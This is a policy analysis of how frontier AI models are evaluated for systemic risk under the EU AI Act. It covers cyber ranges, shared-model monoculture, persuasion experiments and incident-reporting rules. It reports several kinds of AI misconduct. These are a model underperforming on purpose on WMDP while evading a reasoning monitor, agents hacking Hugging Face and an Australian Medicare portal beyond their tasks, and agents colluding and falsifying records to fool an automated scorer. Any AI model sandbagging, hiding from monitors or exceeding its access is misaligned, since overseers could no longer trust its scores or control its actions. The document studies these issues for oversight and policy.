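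Removing a model's refusals doesn't guarantee its best performance. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer dangerous questions. On the protein-prediction task, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. OpenAI reports the higher figure, which is the safer choice when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This matters most for tests of propensity. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of trials and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it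 may be better at spotting decoys. OpenAI warns that a lack of failures in such tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

A model that recognises a capability test could also do badly on purpose. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to underperform on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If the pass mark had been 80%, Astra would have appeared to be below the threshold when it was actually above it. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show whether it tends to underperform on its own.

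Deliberate underperformance mainly threatens findings that a model lacks a capability. Astra's successful attack on the browser shows capability regardless of the model's motives. The finding that Astra is below the Critical level in biology is more vulnerable because it depends on low scores, which a capable model could produce on purpose. There is no sign that Astra held back on those four tasks, and its scores are close to those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much worse at hiding such behaviour. But as models get better at controlling what they reveal, low scores will become weaker evidence, and developers will need other checks, such as training a model further on a task to see whether its score jumps.

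## Evaluating the risk of major accidents and critical-sector disruption

Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors but doesn't distinguish between their possible causes, which each need a different kind of evidence. For example, ten hospitals in one region could lose their computer systems on the same day because a criminal used an AI model to attack them, because an AI agent damaged something they rely on while trying to finish an unrelated task, or because all ten depended on the same model and it failed.

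| Cause of the disruption | What a capability test can show | What else an evaluator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses the model | Whether the model can do the hard parts of the attack | Who would try, and how well the target can defend itself and recover |
| The model acts harmfully by itself | Whether it could do the damage | Whether it tends to, and which systems it can reach |
| Many organisations depend on a model that fails | Very little | How many share it, and how well they manage without it |

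### Attacks on simulated networks

To avoid testing AI models on real infrastructure such as a working power station, testers use cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of the kinds of network an attacker would face. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two of them. One imitates a company's office network, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, or about 14 hours for a human expert. The other imitates an industrial control system, the equipment that runs physical machinery, and an attack on it takes seven steps. The testers gave each model a fixed number of tokens and counted the steps it completed.

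The institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the office network, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Giving models ten times as many tokens improved results by up to 59%. On the industrial range, the newest models completed an average of fewer than 1.5 of the seven steps.

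These results were soon out of date. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished the office attack in three of ten attempts. It didn't finish the industrial attack, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network around the machinery, so the failure didn't show much about its skill with industrial controls. In May, the institute reported that a newer version had finished the industrial attack too, in three of ten attempts. Because ten attempts is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for a true success rate based on three successes is wide, from about 7% to 65%.

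Even an exact success rate would not be the chance of a blackout. The ranges had no defenders watching the network, and a model that set off an alarm paid no price for it. That matters a great deal if an attacker can keep trying. With a 30% chance of success each time, an attacker who gets ten independent attempts will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

If defenders notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out, the figure stays at 30%. A real plant also has mechanical safety devices, and staff who may be able to run it by hand. If these prevented serious damage in nine of ten successful intrusions, the 30% would fall to 3%. Engineers who know the plant have to provide the nine-in-ten estimate, because it can't be measured on a simulated network.

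Range tests can also understate the danger, because a well-funded attacker could run hundreds of agents for weeks and let them share what they learn. This kind of cooperation made a difference in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, without an attacker having to organise it.

### When the model does the damage by itself

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the trouble usually started with agents whose tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found one another. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information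 for the group, which let the agents do things none could have done alone.

METR found that they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. They joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read more than a thousand very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The counts are therefore approximate.

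High scores on the hacking test would have told OpenAI that its agents could attack a company like Hugging Face, but not that they would. Tests of that tendency, such as OpenAI's later one with decoy targets, can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose an agent attacks an outside system in one run out of a million. A test of 1,000 runs has a probability of

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

of finding nothing. In a billion runs, the agent would do it about a thousand times. Numbers of that size are realistic, since a later OpenAI review of past incidents covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports.

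That review found a break-in unrelated to hacking tests. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything.

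The task was routine work that a junior analyst might get. A safety team that tested agents only on tasks that look dangerous could easily have missed this tendency. A better test would also give agents routine tasks that they can't complete by legitimate means, run many agents at once, and count how often they cross a boundary.

### Ten separate systems or one shared one

A model can cause a major disruption without attacking anything. Suppose each of ten hospitals uses an AI system to sort incoming patients by urgency, and each system fails on 1% of days. If the ten systems are independent, the chance that all of them fail on the same day is

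0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which is practically never. If the hospitals share one system, they all fail together on 1% of days, or between three and four days a year.

| | Ten independent systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average hospital-days lost per year | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Days per year with at least one hospital affected | About 35 | 3.65 |
| Days with three or more hospitals affected | About one every 24 years | 3.65 a year |
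| Days with all ten affected | Practically never | 3.65 a year |

The average loss is the same in both cases, and no single hospital is worse off with the shared system, but the hospitals are less able to help each other. If the region can cope with two affected hospitals by sending patients to the other eight, independent failures overwhelm it about once in 24 years, while failures of the shared system overwhelm it several times a year.

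Testing the model can't distinguish these two regions, because the failure rate is 1% in both. Improving the model may not help either. Suppose a new version fails on only 0.5% of days, and ten more hospitals adopt it as a result. The new version would score higher on reliability tests, but the average loss would still be 36.5 hospital-days a year, and each failure would affect 20 hospitals at once instead of ten.

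Buying from different suppliers gives less protection if they all build on the same model. If half of each product's failures come from a shared model and the rest are independent, all ten hospitals still fail together on about 0.5% of days, or nearly two days a year. Hacker and colleagues call this dependence a monoculture, and point out that the AI Act's focus on training compute may overlook smaller AI systems deeply integrated into critical infrastructure. A modest model used in every hospital could do more damage by failing than a far more capable one used in only a few.

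### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Even if ten hospitals used ten different models, the models could all tend to be wrong about the same patients. Hacker and colleagues treat such correlated failures as a separate level of systemic risk. Their example is financial firms whose models, trained on similar data, all react to a shock in the same way and make the market more volatile. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

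Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer, or with a similar design, tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

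When leading models make the same errors, a hospital group gains less from using one to check another. Suppose each model misjudges 5% of patients. If their errors were independent, both would misjudge 0.25% of patients. If half of each model's errors were shared, both would misjudge 2.5%, ten times as many.

Some of the agreement in the study may come from the test itself. A few questions have a faulty answer key, and good models will then agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong. Multiple-choice questions also give models very few ways to be wrong, unlike a conversation with a patient. The 60% figure therefore doesn't apply directly to hospitals, but it is a good reason not to assume that models from different companies fail independently.

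### Evidence about dependence

An evaluator has to study a sector to find out how much it depends on a model, and can start with past failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals, airlines and banks. Testing how well the software detected malicious programs would not have indicated the scale of the disruption, which came from the number of organisations that had installed it.

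Market shares can provide an earlier warning if they are measured for models as well as products. If four companies each supply a quarter of a country's hospitals and three of them build on the same model, a failure of that model would affect 75% of hospitals, even though the market looks reasonably diverse when measured by product. Hospitals may not know which model their products use, so a regulator may have to ask the suppliers.

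Stress tests measure what happens after an AI system fails. A hospital can switch off its system for a day, with extra staff ready, and see how long patients wait and whether staff remember the manual procedure. This is probably the most direct evidence available, but a planned exercise at one hospital is much easier to handle than a sudden failure at ten. Staff may also lose the skills to work without the system, so a hospital that coped well in the first year could do badly in the fifth. A system that gives plausible wrong answers is harder to simulate than one that stops working, because nobody knows when to switch to the manual procedure.

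EU financial law already combines some of this evidence. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors can designate a supplier as critical after considering which institutions rely on it and how easily they could replace it. Supervisors could assess reliance on an AI model in the same way, without testing its hacking or biology capabilities.

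### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the definition in Article 3(49), quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- A person dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
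- There is a "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure".
- Someone breaches obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.
- There is serious harm to property or the environment.

The requirement that a disruption be irreversible excludes many disruptions. If the shared hospital system failed for a day and then worked normally again, the disruption would be serious but probably not irreversible. It would count as a serious incident only if it also caused one of the other harms, such as a patient's death because of a delay.

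According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 treats "serious" and "irreversible" as separate requirements and ties seriousness to an imminent threat. However, the draft covers high-risk AI systems and explicitly excludes the duty on providers of systemic-risk models (European Commission, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that a single system causes each incident, when several systems can interact and their effects can build up. The criticism also applies to shared dependence, since ten hospitals might each see a minor fault in their own software and none would know that the other nine had the same one.

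Under the Code of Practice, the deadlines for the provider's initial report run from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces these deadlines.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model | 5 days |
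| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period begins once the provider reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The provider must describe the harm, the chain of events and its response, then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must submit a final report, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes in its account of the Commission's reporting template.

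The Code sets a separate reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's list of harms doesn't include them. Because the Act's definitions take priority wherever the two conflict, a provider could argue that a breach that harmed nobody and damaged nothing was not a serious incident. The Code also defines a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, but sets no deadline for reporting one. Near misses come up only as background in a report on an incident that did happen.

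### The Hugging Face break-in under these definitions

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the Code's wording well, since it was a cyberattack that compromised part of a company's working systems. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July. On 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. The Code's five days, counted from OpenAI's conclusion, would have ended on 25 July.

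Under the Act itself, the result is less certain. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and nobody was hurt, so the most plausible of the four harms is probably serious harm to property. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office.

The other difficulty is that the model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duties in Article 55 apply only once a model is on the market. OpenAI has signed the Code, under which companies are expected to report incidents throughout a model's life, including during development, but the Code is voluntary. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and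 the limit on Article 55 would not exempt its part if it was already on the EU market. By October, the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

The break-in fell far short of California's thresholds for a catastrophe, but the state also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows "materially increased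 catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought it uncertain whether the break-in met these conditions. They noted in July that it was unclear from public reports whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's findings in August made it easier to argue that there was deception. Agents had researched how to falsify records of what they did, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the company.

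The condition about catastrophic risk is still the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the law is meant to address. But several hundred agents organised the attack without being told to, and a similar group could do far more damage in a power company's network. The law gives no guidance on how to weigh these points. Developers must also reach a view on them before they have to report anything, although officials may need the report to judge the risk.

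### The Medicare breach and the two months before anyone noticed

The Medicare breach is harder to fit into the definitions. The agent read some non-public files on a statistics portal, which is a cyberattack, but perhaps not a "serious" breach. There is no sign that it disrupted payments or treatment. It is also unclear whether EU reporting rules would apply to harm in Australia. If a serious incident could have happened there, "near miss" is probably the best description.

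Neither event comes close to severe harm as OpenAI defines it. But the company's capability thresholds don't depend on the damage done, so even a less harmful incident can be evidence that a model has reached one. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for the High level in cybersecurity, which includes automating the discovery and use of software flaws. The other event involved only one flaw in one public portal, so it is much weaker evidence.

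| Definition | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: serious incident | Arguable | Probably not met |
| Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach | Met | Arguable |
| California: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Not met | Not met |
| California: critical safety incident | Arguable | Probably not met |
| OpenAI: severe harm | Not met | Not met |
| OpenAI: High cyber capability | Good evidence | Weak evidence |

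Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct implications of the breach were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements are reasonable. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal to finish a research task might also break into a hospital's records or a water company's controls if it had a reason to. That possibility counts for little under definitions that depend on the damage already done.

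The government plans a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. In this case, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 29 days before the email. A strict deadline could have removed most of those 29 days from the delay, but not the 54 days before them, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

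The same problem arose in Europe. According to TNW, OpenAI agents spent two months passing messages through an abandoned German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts before OpenAI or the AI Office did. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. Nothing was stolen and no one has demonstrated measurable harm, so it isn't clear which of the Code's deadlines applied.

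## Evaluating effects on democratic processes

When an AI agent breaks into a company's network, investigators can usually work out what it did and when. Harm to an election is harder to trace, because ballots are secret and each voter's choice has many causes. Suppose a country is holding a referendum and a popular chatbot argues for a Yes vote. To find out whether the chatbot threatens the democratic process, an evaluator would need to answer four questions.

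| Question | How to measure it | Why a "yes" doesn't settle the next question |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model change people's beliefs? | Survey people before and after a conversation, and compare them with a control group | It may have persuaded them with true and relevant facts |
| Does it do so by deception or other manipulation? | Check its claims and look for tactics such as false urgency | Very few voters may have such a conversation |
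| How many people does it reach? | Study how people use chatbots in ordinary life | The effect may fade before the vote, or an opposing campaign may cancel it out |
| Does it alter the election or the public debate? | Compare votes, turnout or trust among similar groups with different exposure | This is the harm itself |

A "no" to one of the first two questions doesn't rule out harm either. A chatbot could give millions of people the wrong election date without any persuasive skill or intention to deceive.

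### How far a conversation can move opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the first question, which involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final ratings of people whom a model tried to persuade and those of a control group.

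The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views by nearly 12 points in conversation. Reading a 200-word message by the same kind of model had a much smaller effect. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept between 36% and 42% of the initial change.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and humans in 18,978 conversations. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were more persuasive than ordinary volunteers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves.

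The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much they can write. The models normally replied almost instantly with about 300 words, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

When the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

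A change of opinion also doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. In two studies with 14,779 UK adults, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on actions such as signing real petitions. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at prompting political action. A test that measures only opinions could therefore misrank models by how much they influence political behaviour.

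In the researchers' own test of behaviour, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Are the most advanced models more persuasive?

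Persuasion is a systemic risk under the AI Act only if it is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. If that means the most advanced models must pose a significantly higher risk, then whether persuasion qualifies depends on what makes a model persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared several possible causes in their 2025 experiments.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 points |
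| Selecting the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, in open-weight models | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points |

More compute made models more persuasive, but the effect was clearest among models that the researchers had given the same conversational training. Among models that developers had refined in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable relationship between compute and persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about three points more persuasive than an August 2024 version that was probably the same size. The researchers estimated that a gain that large from compute alone would take about a hundred times as much compute.

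The second row of the table involves a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much each draft reply will change someone's mind. Adding one to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, while training GPT-4o took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵.

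These results make it hard to argue that only the most advanced models are politically persuasive. If a model at the threshold moves people by 9 points and one with ten times the compute moves them by 10.6, a provider could reasonably deny that the difference is significant. Very ordinary models can also write quickly and at length, which gave AI its advantage over the debaters. The main weakness of this argument is that the evidence is dated, since the 2025 study included no model newer than May 2025. Later models may have improved by more than the trend predicts.

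Personalisation had the smallest effect in the table, although many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. The researchers tried several methods, some using participants' age, gender and party, and none added more than one point.

### Persuasion with and without deception

The Code of Practice's definition of harmful manipulation covers "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, so it probably excludes persuasion by accurate arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Such persuasion could change an election result without any manipulation.

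Persuasive models often get their facts wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

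A model told to supply as many facts as possible may make more false claims by mistake, without any intent to deceive. Mistakes and deliberate distortion both misinform voters, but only deliberate distortion clearly fits the Code's definition, and fact-checking can't show whether a false claim was deliberate.

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for manipulative tactics directly in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In one condition, they gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

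In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or false urgency, when the researchers had asked for such tactics, and 8.8% did when they hadn't. Both versions of the model generally influenced people more than the cards did, but the more manipulative version was not significantly more effective than the other. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups was associated with more.

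Evaluators therefore need to measure a model's tactics separately from how much it changes people's minds, because neither can be inferred from the other. The results also depended on the setting. The model was most effective on financial decisions and least effective on health, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that the ranking of models changed from one task to another. A regulator probably can't rely on a single manipulation score as it might on a general capability index.

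### What happens in ordinary use

All of these experiments had people talk with a model that was trying to influence them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

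For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote, hidden persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% confidence interval for hidden persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its true effect on the vote could be zero.

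People rarely saw the hidden arguments. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered the subject. These figures came after the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to the service because exposure was so low in the first five weeks. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

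Timing also explains part of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people had encountered the hidden arguments days or weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the hidden arguments' effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure. However, people who raised such topics may differ from the rest.

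A determined company might have a larger effect, since it could train the model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions. But Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election than on basic income, about which few Americans have firm views. Hidden persuasion could also lose the company customers, because participants rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

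An evaluator needs usage data to estimate reach, and mostly only the provider has it. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. The share of people who had such conversations could be much higher. At a rate of 0.51%, someone who has 200 conversations with a chatbot during a campaign would have about one on elections.

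### From opinions to votes

In the invented referendum, the number of people who switch sides depends on both the model and how people use it:

votes changed = voters × share reached × share who switch × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose ten million people vote, and a conversation with the chatbot moves opinion by an average of 10 points towards Yes. If each two-point shift makes 1% of the people who had the conversation switch sides, 5% of them switch at first.

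That conversion rate is a guess, and it will vary with the issue. In the experiment on basic income, the open conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of about 12 points on a 100-point scale and shifted the hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points. But a loyal party supporter could move 12 points towards the other party's candidate and still vote the same way.

The table varies only reach and persistence. It assumes that 40% of the effect remains after a month and 15% after ten months, close to what the two sets of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found.

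| Voters reached | Conversation on election day | One month before | Ten months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (50,000 people) | 2,500 votes | 1,000 votes | 375 votes |
| 5% (500,000 people) | 25,000 votes | 10,000 votes | 3,750 votes |
| 30% (3 million people) | 150,000 votes | 60,000 votes | 22,500 votes |

The model is equally persuasive in every cell, but the number of votes it changes varies from 375 to 150,000. If No would otherwise have won by 40,000 votes, Yes needs just over 20,000 people to switch, which happens in four of the nine cells. A model twice as persuasive would double the number of votes changed, while reaching 30% of voters instead of 0.5% would multiply it by 60.

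A weak effect with wide reach can matter more than a strong effect with narrow reach. If a company secretly altered a chatbot that three million voters use, and this shifted their votes by one percentage point, 30,000 votes would change, compared with 25,000 from openly trying to persuade half a million people on election day. But if the true shift could be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points, as in the experiment, the company's side could lose 48,000 votes, gain 111,000, or end up anywhere in between. Even an experiment with more than 3,000 people can't show whether such a scheme would fail or decide a close referendum.

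The calculation also ignores the possibility that the No campaign has its own chatbot. If that chatbot were equally persuasive and reached as many people, the two effects would largely cancel out in the final count, even though many people had changed their minds.

Effects on public debate are even harder to calculate because they can't be counted in votes. If trust in the official vote count fell from 70% to 50% over six years, an evaluator trying to estimate the effect of chatbots would need repeated surveys and a comparison with similar places where people used them less. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that studying one-to-one conversations only partly addresses harm to groups or whole societies. They also didn't test the use of AI to write material for influence campaigns, which could affect people who never talk to a chatbot.

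### Three policies on persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The second version, from April 2025, dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead address it through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Persuasion also fits poorly with the framework's criteria, which give priority to risks of sudden or irreversible harm on a very large scale.

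A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of topics for research. He considered persuasion's inclusion in the first version a strength that other companies' frameworks lacked.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. As currently worded in version 3.1 of its framework, the threshold covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, reasoning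 that the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself.

The Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which is one of its four specified risks. A provider that could decide for itself whether to treat manipulation as a risk might never test for it. OpenAI is a signatory, so it has to assess manipulation even though its main framework doesn't track it.

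The experiments give OpenAI's position some support. Reach and timing seem to matter at least as much as the model's persuasive skill, and rules on campaigning can limit reach, which a capability threshold can't. But OpenAI's rules don't bind someone who trains a small open-weight model to persuade, and they offer little protection if the provider itself wants to influence its users. Persuasion is also easier to measure safely than help with biological weapons, so the difficulty of testing is not a good reason to leave it out.

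### The manipulation test for Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind has used a manipulation test in deciding whether to release a model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study with 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The rest read cards with common arguments for or against a position. The testers then compared how many people in each group changed their views, offered to donate to a related cause or agreed to sign a petition.

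Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were far below the company's alert threshold, so the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level for manipulation. Since the model was also below the critical levels in every other domain, the company judged it acceptable to release.

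The study's sample limits what the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro can show. Only 421 people in all talked to a chatbot. Even if 421 had talked to each model, and half of each group had changed their views, the margin of error on the difference between the models would be about seven percentage points either way. A new model could therefore be several points more persuasive than the old one without the study detecting it. The participants were also all in the UK, and Akbulut and colleagues' later results suggest that people in India might have responded differently.

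The testers found Gemini 3 Pro worse than its predecessor in one respect: it used manipulative tactics more often, even without instructions to persuade anyone. This had little effect on the decision because Google DeepMind's threshold concerns how well a model can manipulate people, not how often it uses such tactics. The company said it had seen no evidence that the extra tactics made the model more effective, and that it would keep monitoring them.

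## What the law requires of model evaluation, and who checks it

Google DeepMind chose the study design, comparison group and alert threshold it used to assess Gemini 3 Pro's ability to manipulate people. EU law leaves most such choices to the developer but requires it to justify them to the AI Office. Article 55 of the AI Act requires, in general terms, that providers of systemic-risk models evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the models' systemic risks. The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but according to Mätzler, the AI Office expects providers that haven't signed to comply in some other way.

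### From a list of risks to an estimate

Suppose a company has trained its first large chatbot with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. The chatbot does much worse than the leading models on tests of dangerous capabilities. The company has signed the Code and wants to sell the model in Europe.

The company must first write a framework, which is much the same as a company safety policy. It must do so within four weeks of notifying the European Commission and at least two weeks before release. The framework explains how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and estimates when the company's models will become more dangerous than any it has now. The company also chooses when to run quick automated tests during development, such as at each doubling of training compute. Before release, it must complete the full cycle that the Commission sets out in the Code's Safety and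 Security chapter.

The company first identifies the model's systemic risks, including the four that the Code specifies, and writes scenarios for each. For cyberattacks, one scenario might be that a criminal gang uses the model to break into a payroll company. Staff then gather information that doesn't depend on this model, such as records of past attacks, interviews with experts and the abilities of other models on the market. OpenAI and Google DeepMind look for paths to severe harm in a similar way.

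The tests that follow have a wider scope than most company policies require. They cover "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Effects are what the model does to people or institutions, such as changing voters' opinions. Because of the "and/or", a company could argue that testing capabilities is enough for a particular risk. The company must also include some open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

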